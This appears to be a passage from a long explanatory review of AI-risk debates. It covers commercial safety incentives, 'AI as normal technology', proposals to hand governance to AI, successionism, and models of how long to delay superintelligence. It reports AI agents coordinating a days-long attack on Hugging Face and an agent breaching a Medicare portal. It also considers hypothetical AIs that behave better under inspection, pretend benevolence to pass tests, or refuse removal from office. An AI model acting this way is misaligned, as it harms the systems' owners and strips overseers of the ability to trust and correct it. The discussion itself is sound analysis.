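Others were confident about language models themselves. In a 2023 debate that Shapira republished in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the researcher Quintin Pope said alignment had been "basically solved". *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by segyges, quotes the view that existing models pose no significant existential threat because they seem to lack coherent agency. That reason is obsolete now that agents coordinate an attack for days, though this doesn't settle whether the conclusion is right.

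The history of technology is more mixed than the jet engine suggests. The dates in this table are for the United States.

| Technology | Who suffered from early failures | What helped to make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Owners, and insurers who paid for fires | A testing laboratory that insurers backed from 1894 |
| Steamboats | Passengers and crew | Federal inspection, which became effective only after a second law in 1852 |
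| Cars | Occupants and pedestrians | Better cars and roads, then federal standards after 1966 |
| Medicines | Patients, who couldn't judge the product | Evidence of safety before sale, required from 1938 after a toxic syrup killed about 100 people |
| Leaded petrol | Everyone who breathed the exhaust | Government limits from the 1970s |

The history of car safety supports both sides. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, before any federal safety standards for cars, and have since fallen to about 1.3. Aviation is a poor example of progress without rules, because governments had been certifying aircraft for decades by the time the first jet airliners took off. Aircraft makers and airlines themselves lobbied for the 1926 federal aviation law because people were afraid to fly. The millennium bug was a repairable engineering problem. ITWeb's *We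 need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* offers it as an example of exaggerated fear, but acknowledges that it took a great deal of repair and testing, which people did before the deadline.

Commercial pressure worked best where the people who suffered from a failure, or their insurers, could take their money elsewhere. It did little about leaded petrol, because drivers liked the product and the harm was spread over everyone. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $1 billion and outsiders $19 billion. On average, the safeguard would save the company only $10 million a year, so the company won't pay for it, even though it would save the company and outsiders $200 million combined. A company that keeps only a small part of the benefits, as with Nordhaus's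 2%, may also bear only a small part of the harm.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no customer could have refused to buy it, and another company had to rebuild its machines. Even when a product is on sale, customers may reward the wrong things. Social Europe blames the recent breaches on training that relentlessly optimizes for narrow measures, including user approval and engagement, and compares the resulting models to cars with impressive engines and faulty brakes. It recommends using simpler measures and confining models to clearly defined tasks. It sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

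The comparison with engines is also weaker for AI that acts on its own, because such AI, unlike an engine, can behave better when an inspector is present or look for a way around the last repair. Engines of the same type can share a defect, but AI agents can also recruit one another, as the July agents did.

If commercial pressure were enough, companies would do safety work without being made to. Special effort would then be unnecessary, but a good outcome could still depend on the safety work.

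### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, took the sceptical side against the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). In April 2025 each published a longer account of the future. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though both changed nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of organisations learning to use those products. When factories first bought electric motors, many just replaced the steam engine with one. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar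 delay with AI, particularly in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and rules are strict.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of the direction of change in these claims, apart from its speed. The slow adoption they expect most directly contradicts the third claim, and they doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. They expect people to keep AI under control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and they think this will make up much of human work.

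They don't claim that AI is good by nature. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks, and defences at the points where attacks would arrive. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would rather improve e-mail filters than rely on the model to refuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

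Part of the 2026 record supports them. Hugging Face recovered well from the July attack, and the open-weight model it used to analyse the break-in is an example of wide access helping defenders. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a similar lesson from another incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He considers this a mundane danger, and thinks the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford and has argued that something like AGI may already exist, goes further. In a conversation about the Hugging Face attack published by Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and puts it on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. (The comparison is odd, since nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on building aliens.)

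Slow adoption offers less protection than it seems to, however. A hospital that takes twenty years to adopt AI avoids depending on it too early, but an AI agent can break into the hospital's computers at any time in those years. AI companies are also the fastest to adopt their own products. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within months, without the patients or regulators that slow a hospital down. If AI does speed up its own development, the most dangerous systems may exist inside these companies long before the rest of the economy has adjusted to earlier ones. Resilience and repair after release also work only if people survive the harm.

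*AI as Normal Technology* is therefore mostly an argument for a different kind of safety work. If it is right, governments should spend less on aligning a hypothetical superintelligence and more on making hospitals, banks and power grids resilient. *The Three AI Pills* suggests that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about its future capabilities, and that seems true here. Someone who is unsure how fast AI will advance has good reason to fund both kinds of work. The main conflict is over measures such as licensing and secrecy, which might keep a dangerous model away from criminals but would also leave fewer people able to build defences against it.

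## Should humans stay in charge if an AI could be trusted to govern better?

Even if safety work lets people build AI systems that are honest, kind and far better than any politician at running a country, people would still have to decide whether to let those systems govern. Handover means deliberately giving AI systems the final say over humanity's direction, for humanity's benefit. In autumn 2026, the leading AI companies began to quarrel openly about it.

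### Ball's "silent consensus"

Much of the dispute began with a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House AI adviser, gave at Harvard on 22 October. He later turned it into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and make the goods, all better than rivals whose staff also use AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. If the same happens throughout the economy, competition will push people out of commercial decisions, and markets may serve machines' demands as much as people's. Ball doesn't claim to know what comes next. Machines that cared about people might make them rich, a small group might hold extraordinary power, or everyone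 might become irrelevant. In each case people would no longer direct the world's affairs, which he calls the end of human primacy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes much the same mechanism. Ball adds that many people in his industry expect this outcome and have quietly accepted it. He said they agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). People who are resigned to the outcome need evidence that it could be prevented, whereas people who approve of it need an argument for why human rule is worth keeping.

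Ball thinks people are entitled to go on directing civilisation because they built it, according to a report of his lecture in The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. He would let AI systems join the conversation but thinks it should remain a "human conversation", an attitude he calls "human chauvinism".

Building something doesn't give someone a strong claim to run it forever. The descendants of a town's founders don't get to govern it. Ball's argument is more convincing if he means that these institutions shape people's lives, so those people should decide. A wiser neighbour has no right to take over a family's affairs, even if the family manages them badly. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, offers a religious reason. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that he cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion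 over the Earth. That reason applies no matter how well an AI governs, but only for people who share the belief.

The Salient's critic agrees that people should stay in charge but thinks Ball can't explain why. If human rule is valuable only because it is human, Ball has little to say to someone who asks what is good about it. The critic wants an account based on virtue and the freedom to choose well, and doubts that the knowledge Ball hopes AI will give people would make anyone care more about humanity. The critic also attacks Ball's remedies, which reportedly include agreements between government and industry not to build certain systems, restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. These measures might prevent rule by AI but leave citizens under a human monopoly.

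The second criticism is stronger, because Ball would concentrate power to keep it in human hands. The first requires more than his argument needs, since people who disagree deeply about virtue can still agree that they, and not someone wiser, should settle their disagreements. But Ball still needs to say how much worse human rule could be before he would give it up. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, his August post, accepts that individual autonomy will sometimes reduce security and economic growth, which leaves open how large a loss would be too large.

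### Alexander's case for handover

Scott Alexander defends the idea in *Against Against Handover*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He complains that critics confuse two views. Successionists want AI to replace people or override their interests, which he considers very bad. People who favour handover put human interests first and think aligned AI in positions of power might serve those interests best.

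Alexander suspects that handing government to an AI sounds wrong mainly to people who see the state as the expression of a nation's life and want one of their own to lead it. He prefers the liberal view that a state is a service provider, which helps individuals achieve their goals by supplying order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually use them. He sees no reason to make an exception for legislators or presidents, who already call themselves public servants.

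Alexander's weakest proposal is to use AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group. It is meant to prevent coups by would-be tyrants, who could use obedient AI to replace the workers and soldiers who now stand in their way. Sharing command of an AI army among the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs wouldn't be enough, because those few people could divide power among themselves. Requiring 51% of voters to approve every order with their own cryptographic keys might work, but Alexander doubts that anyone would adopt such a system. Relying on AI soldiers loyal to democracy would already be a kind of handover, since protecting the constitution would ultimately depend on the machines' values. He thinks this differs from relying on human soldiers mainly in being more final.

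He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. Its generals overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, claiming both times to protect that republic. An army loyal to democracy has to judge when an elected government has stopped being democratic, and AI soldiers trained the same way might all misjudge this at once.

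Honest soldiers could also end up protecting a corrupt government. Alexander imagines politicians who use AI-written propaganda to frighten voters into electing them and then enrich their friends. So he proposes a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. In his example, voters choose between four well-known human politicians and "Claude 10". By assumption, Claude 10 can't lie, wants nothing for itself, consults others where it is weak and agrees with the voter on policy more than any rival does. Most people will suspect a hidden flaw, but Alexander asks them to set that aside and say whether they would vote for it. He adds that another fifty years of political decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some kind of annihilation, so human rule isn't a safe default.

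The next proposal gives every citizen an AI delegate. Citizens would train their delegates by writing essays, answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit and the few points on which they disagree. Each delegate would then negotiate with all the others for thousands of hours and vote as its citizen would with more knowledge and time. Citizens could override their delegates. Alexander thinks this could combine the strengths of representative and direct democracy, since elected representatives may be corrupt and voters in referendums rarely have time to find the clause that pays a special interest. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among the possible defences against losing influence, so the same proposal can be seen as a way of handing over power or of keeping it. Much depends on whether a delegate's votes reflect a prediction of what its citizen thinks or a judgment about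 what she ought to think.

Alexander calls his strongest proposal "God". Once people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes the proposal in *Handing over humanity* and thinks it is the one Alexander favours.

Comparing government to a service works much better for the milder proposals. A city tells its rubbish collectors what to collect and can replace them, and a citizen has similar control over an AI delegate she can overrule. An AI free to govern as it chose would decide what the service was for, and citizens would have no one to complain to and no way to switch providers.

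### What would people lose under a good ruler?

John Stuart Mill considered almost this case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a despot of superhuman ability who managed all of a people's affairs well, and he still thought this would be a bad way to govern. He argued that people who never take part in decisions stop thinking about them and become passive. His argument is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong. Citizens with plenty of leisure and honest AI advisers might run their towns, clubs and churches energetically even if they had no say over national policy.

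Self-rule might also matter apart from its effect on people's characters. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than someone doesn't by itself give anyone the right to give her orders. A patient may refuse a treatment, for example, even if her doctor knows it is best. On this view, Claude 10's excellent qualities don't by themselves give it a right to govern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI.

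An AI that won a fair election, and that voters could remove, wouldn't be an autocrat in the usual sense. The argument from self-rule is strongest against a handover that is permanent or that people never agreed to. Teslo can't see at what point most of humanity would consent, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Even a majority vote for handover would bind the minority and everyone born later. Existing constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but those people can amend them.

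Ezra Klein, in an analysis for the New York Times, imagines that Americans can press a button that makes China by far the most powerful country in the world. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they can never get their power back. He thinks the future that AI's investors hope for is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. Anyone who wouldn't press the button presumably wants something besides wealth and comfort. However, people might refuse because they distrust a rival state as well as because they want to govern themselves, and Alexander could reply that the example appeals to the national feeling he wants people to set aside.

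Defenders of handover can also point out that most people have very little political power to lose. A single vote among 150 million almost never changes a result. A farmer in North Korea has no say in how he is governed, and a benevolent AI might give him food, safety and freedom of speech without taking away any influence. The critics' best answer is that he would be better off with all those things and a vote, and that a human dictator eventually dies, while an AI might rule indefinitely.

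### Could anyone know that an AI deserved the trust?

Alexander's strongest proposal applies only after people have established that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts they ever could. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be benevolent. They test it, and it passes, as a benevolent system always would. If nine in ten pretenders would recognise the tests and pass too, the chance that this system is pretending falls only to about 9%. If one in ten would, it falls to about 1%. Repeating the tests won't help if a pretender that passes one can pass them all.

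Countries have usually survived choosing bad rulers, even though people can't read a human ruler's mind any more than an AI's, because human rulers age, depend on other people's help and face opponents of roughly their own ability. People could give an AI minor offices first and extend its powers as its record grew. That would expose incompetence and many kinds of dishonesty, but it would reveal much less about an AI that was behaving well only until it held an office from which nobody could remove it.

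How bad a mistake would be depends on whether people could undo it, and this differs between Alexander's proposals.

| Proposal | How people might end it | What might prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| AI soldiers loyal to democracy | Pass a law to retrain or disband them | The soldiers judge the law undemocratic |
| An elected AI president | Vote it out | It uses its office to manipulate voters |
| Personal AI delegates | Overrule them or vote directly | Citizens no longer follow the issues well enough to disagree |
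| A godlike AI with a free hand | Ask it to step down | It decides that people are better off if it stays |

A trustworthy AI president would leave office after losing an election, but an untrustworthy one might not, so people can rely least on elections to remove an AI when they most need to. This makes the risk of an irreversible handover of power a stronger objection than it first seems. Even a term limit protects people only if someone other than the AI can enforce it.

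Irreversibility is also a reason to wait that even supporters of eventual handover could accept. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, the most concrete account of handover. In that plan, handover comes after years of delay. Researchers could use those years to study systems that people can still overrule. More time would allow a better-informed choice, but it wouldn't resolve Teslo's question about who gets to make it.

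### Should AI replace humanity altogether?

Successionists don't need to show that AI would govern people well, because their view doesn't require people to still exist. Teslo calls "The Silicon Man", by the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, the best account of the successionist impulse. Davis proposes that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, since "man evolved to mine the silicon". She compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. Elon Musk has used the same comparison and called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition". Teslo takes this to mean that Musk accepts succession, though Musk also warns that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

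Richard Sutton gave a more systematic argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no authority speaks for all of humanity or could settle how the world should be run. He also says that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He encourages people to see it as a great transition in the history of the universe, and to consider taking pride in AI as they would in their children.

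Even if every step of that argument is right, it predicts an outcome without giving us a reason to welcome it. The first step also describes a political situation that people might change, at least enough to agree on limits for a few very large projects. Davis's version has a similar gap. Evolution produced creatures that can mine silicon, but they can also start wars, and we don't conclude that war is humanity's purpose.

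The comparison with children is more persuasive, since many parents hope their children will surpass them. But parents don't normally expect their children to push them aside while they are still alive, and they know a child can feel joy and pain. Nobody knows whether AI systems can, and if they can't, a universe full of their achievements might contain no one to enjoy them.

A successionist could answer that future digital minds might be conscious and much happier than people, so replacing us with them would increase total happiness. Someone who cares only about total happiness will find this argument hard to reject. Most people think that creating new happy beings doesn't justify getting rid of existing ones, just as having two happy children wouldn't justify killing an unhappy neighbour. In any case, digital minds could live around other stars without replacing people here.

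### What do the AI companies want?

On 25 November 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says the report described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely. Anthropic replied that Amodei has consistently argued for human control and that the company trains Claude to preserve that control.

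Amodei rejected as absurd the suggestion that he wants to "surrender human free will." He thinks handing government over to AI is a terrible idea, but he has mixed views on letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He expects this to save many lives, though he also wants limits where it threatens jobs or lets AI improve itself too fast.

The evidence against Amodei is thin. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February he spoke of wanting to let AI take over where lives or safety are at stake. That could easily refer to tasks like driving or surgery. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around, but a prediction isn't an endorsement. Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".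 On thezvi, Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a better objection in his newsletter Obsolete. Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, but Lovely thinks such a process would have begun by asking whether to build AGI at all. Amodei told CBS that oversight by a group of democratic governments "would be the work of years". He also thinks AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could exist as early as 2027. If he is right about both, a few companies will have made the most important choices before oversight begins. Lovely accepts that people may reasonably hand particular decisions to machines that decide better, but he objects to a small group of technologists making that choice permanently for everyone else.

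Lovely also assumes that no country's public would vote to build AGI. No country has held such a vote, and people might vote yes if the question included cures for their relatives' diseases. But his argument doesn't depend on how people would vote, because a process can lack consent even if the public would have agreed to it.

Amodei suggests that his rivals' objections are partly marketing, and accuses some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. They have reasons to distance themselves from Anthropic, since they compete with it and reportedly worry that talk of ceding control will turn politicians against the whole industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in November that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control" was "a terrible sales pitch". That remark addresses the idea's appeal rather than its merits, but Altman also said he wanted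 people to have agency over the future.

None of this shows how many people in the industry favour handover. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and Teslo formed her view of the industry within three weeks of moving to San Francisco, but these are impressions, as is Jan Leike's denial that any such consensus exists. A useful survey would ask AI researchers separately whether they think handover is likely, whether they could accept it and whether they want it, because Ball's account suggests that the answers would differ widely.

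### Is there a plan that keeps people in charge?

Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but he thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He accuses the companies of talking vaguely about democracy and hoping that someone, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details. The competition that Ball describes is one reason these alternatives are unstable. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observes that an organisation, whatever its original goal, tends to give more and more of itself to AI because doing so has been the best way to succeed.

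Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, faced the same difficulty in a post on 22 November. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. But Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang also found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang believes the industry can still produce a future in which people have more agency if it departs from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of an alternative and didn't say that Meta would slow down. Fithian proposes immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international agreement with China, according to Common Dreams.

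If Wang is right on both counts, the obvious conclusion is that nobody should build a system that far ahead of people. OpenAI moved some way towards this position on 30 November, when its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

People might also try to keep the final say over a few large questions, such as what powers AI systems have and how to share wealth, and leave the rest to AI. Human slowness would matter less for these questions than in running a company, because constitutions change slowly anyway. But someone would have to stop ambitious firms and governments from abandoning the arrangement, and if they had advanced AI, only AI might be strong enough to stop them. The result would be close to Alexander's weakest proposal, in which machines guard a human constitution. Its designers would have to decide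 who could change the machines' instructions. A few officials with that power might use the machines to take over, but if nobody had it, people would have given up the final say.

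## How much delay is safety work worth?

About 62 million people die every year. If AGI led to cures for disease and ageing, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. But if a company launches AGI too early, it could kill all of the more than eight billion people alive, and nobody would be born after them. How long people should wait depends mainly on whose lives count and on how quickly safety work lowers the risk.

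### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A ten-million-year delay would take away 1% of that time, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. By the same reckoning, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than five millionths of a percentage point.

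Few people would accept everything this argument implies. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, point out that it would require people to reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. The argument also assumes that creating more happy people is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view should put more weight on speed, because people who die before the new technology arrives get nothing from it.

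### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what the person-affecting view implies. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

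(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also delay the launch while safety work makes it less dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that this work cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage every year. The table gives some of his results for how long to wait to maximise the expected years of life of people now alive.

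| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest worthwhile delays occur when safety work progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay for little improvement in safety.

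Many of these waits are short because Bostrom converts 40 years of life expectancy into a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year. Most people's risk actually stays low for decades and then rises steeply, and fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year. With a constant 1% risk of dying each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight and a half years, instead of eight months, for a 20% risk from AI that falls by 10% a year. So his basic model overstates the harm of waiting, at least for the first decade or so.

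The best wait also depends on people's preferences. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years, because the later centuries of a long life count for little. If life after AGI would also be twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next year. These 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. The same 1.3 years of research before AGI, at 10% a year, would cut it only to about 17.4%. Bostrom therefore suggests going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then, if necessary,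 pausing before full deployment.

This advice assumes that a finished system does little harm before it is released. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. No one knows whether the burst of safety progress will happen, either. A company that rushed to AGI hoping for that burst, and didn't get it, would have given up years of earlier safety work for nothing.

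### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year people use it. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra money, so at some point they should stop using it.

Jones finds this point by comparing the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The AI is worth using until this ratio equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one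 before.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these cases, because the ratio of growth to risk is only 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and the results depend heavily on them.

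If risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to well-being, but extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly. Jones finds that large extinction risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces ordinary deaths. This explains most of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's.

Bostrom allows for some risk aversion about years of life, setting it at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. At that level, and if future years count in full, someone with 40 years left would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately if surviving meant she had 80 years left instead. For 1,400 years, she would accept up to about 93%. Many people would probably refuse at much lower risks, and evidence about ordinary lifespans may not tell us much about how people value a thousand extra years.

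In Jones's simple model, waiting also can't make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety pauses and growth that continues without AI, so stopping means giving up less growth. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### An illustration

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the length of a delay depends on. Before AGI arrives, a woman has a chance m of dying each year. If developers launch it after T years of safety work, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is

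r = r₀ · e^(−kT),

where r₀ is the risk today and k measures how fast safety work lowers it. Her chance of living to enjoy AGI is therefore

e^(−mT) · (1 − r).

While the risk is high, waiting protects her from the catastrophe more than it exposes her to an ordinary death. Her chance is greatest when the two effects balance, at

r = m / (m + k).

Suppose m is 1%, r₀ is 20% and k is 0.2, so that the risk halves every three and a half years. The best time to launch is after about seven years, when the risk has fallen to 4.8%. Waiting until then raises her chance of enjoying AGI from 80% to 89%. If k is only 0.02, the formula gives a launch threshold of 33%. Today's risk of 20% is already below that, so launching at once is best.

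| k | Time for the risk to halve | Best wait | Risk at launch | Her chance of enjoying AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | None | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 14 years | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.4% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 7.9 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 2% | 94% |

Nobody has measured k. Researchers would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe at two different times, and they don't agree on the risk at even one time. The AI systems also change between the two estimates, so better safety methods might only keep up with more dangerous systems. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore recommend very different delays if one thinks the field is making rapid progress and the other thinks it has barely begun.

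The table also suggests that speeding up safety work matters more than choosing the perfect launch date. If k is 0.05, even the best delay improves the woman's chance by less than half a percentage point. Raising k to 0.2 would add about eight more percentage points. Money could help speed up the work, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates how much would be worth spending. The values that economists normally put on a life imply that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The right amount depends on how effective the spending is, but Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley likewise think that ordinary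 cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

### Whose interests and wishes count?

The illustration leaves out future people. Suppose that, for their sake, avoiding catastrophe is worth ten times as much as getting everyone now alive safely to AGI. With k at 0.2, the best wait grows from about 7 years to about 20. With k at 0.02, it grows from zero to about 140 years, provided that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. So the dispute over future generations matters most if safety work makes slow progress.

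People alive today would also disagree with one another about when to launch. With k at 0.2 and a risk of 20% today, someone of about 80 in a rich country, with a 5% chance of dying each year, does best if developers launch immediately. A young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying each year would want to wait about 18 years, or somewhat less because that chance will rise as she ages. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

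The people who decide when to launch may have unusual interests too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and worries that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even more. An elderly head of an AI company might therefore launch much earlier than the public would want.

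In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, just as surgeons ask for a patient's consent before operating. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. But if a majority must agree, the elderly and the sick could fairly ask why a healthy majority may decide that they should wait and die.

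Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a related objection in a LessWrong comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may want the world to continue after them, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what each part of a complicated morality implies. His paper says it doesn't support any particular policy.

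Another commenter thinks Bostrom omits an outcome worse than death, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A calculation that counts every launch without extinction as a success leaves out this danger. A delay would reduce the danger only if people also used the time to build institutions.

### What could change during the wait?

A pause can create new dangers. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which one might backfire:

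- Development could move to less careful companies or to secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
- Governments could build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes.
- A temporary pause could become permanent.

Some of these dangers would add to the yearly risk of dying before AGI. If other catastrophes raise this risk, m, from 1% to 2% in the illustration, the best wait falls from seven years to four, and developers should accept a 9% risk at launch. Even a short pause could do harm if it makes the eventual launch more dangerous. The effect of a delay therefore depends heavily on how companies and countries agree on it and enforce it.

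Better medicine could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that medicine would soon reduce age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Several critics argue that he should have treated such medicine as a serious alternative to superintelligence. He agrees that progress in longevity research would justify longer delays, but notes that progress has been slow so far.

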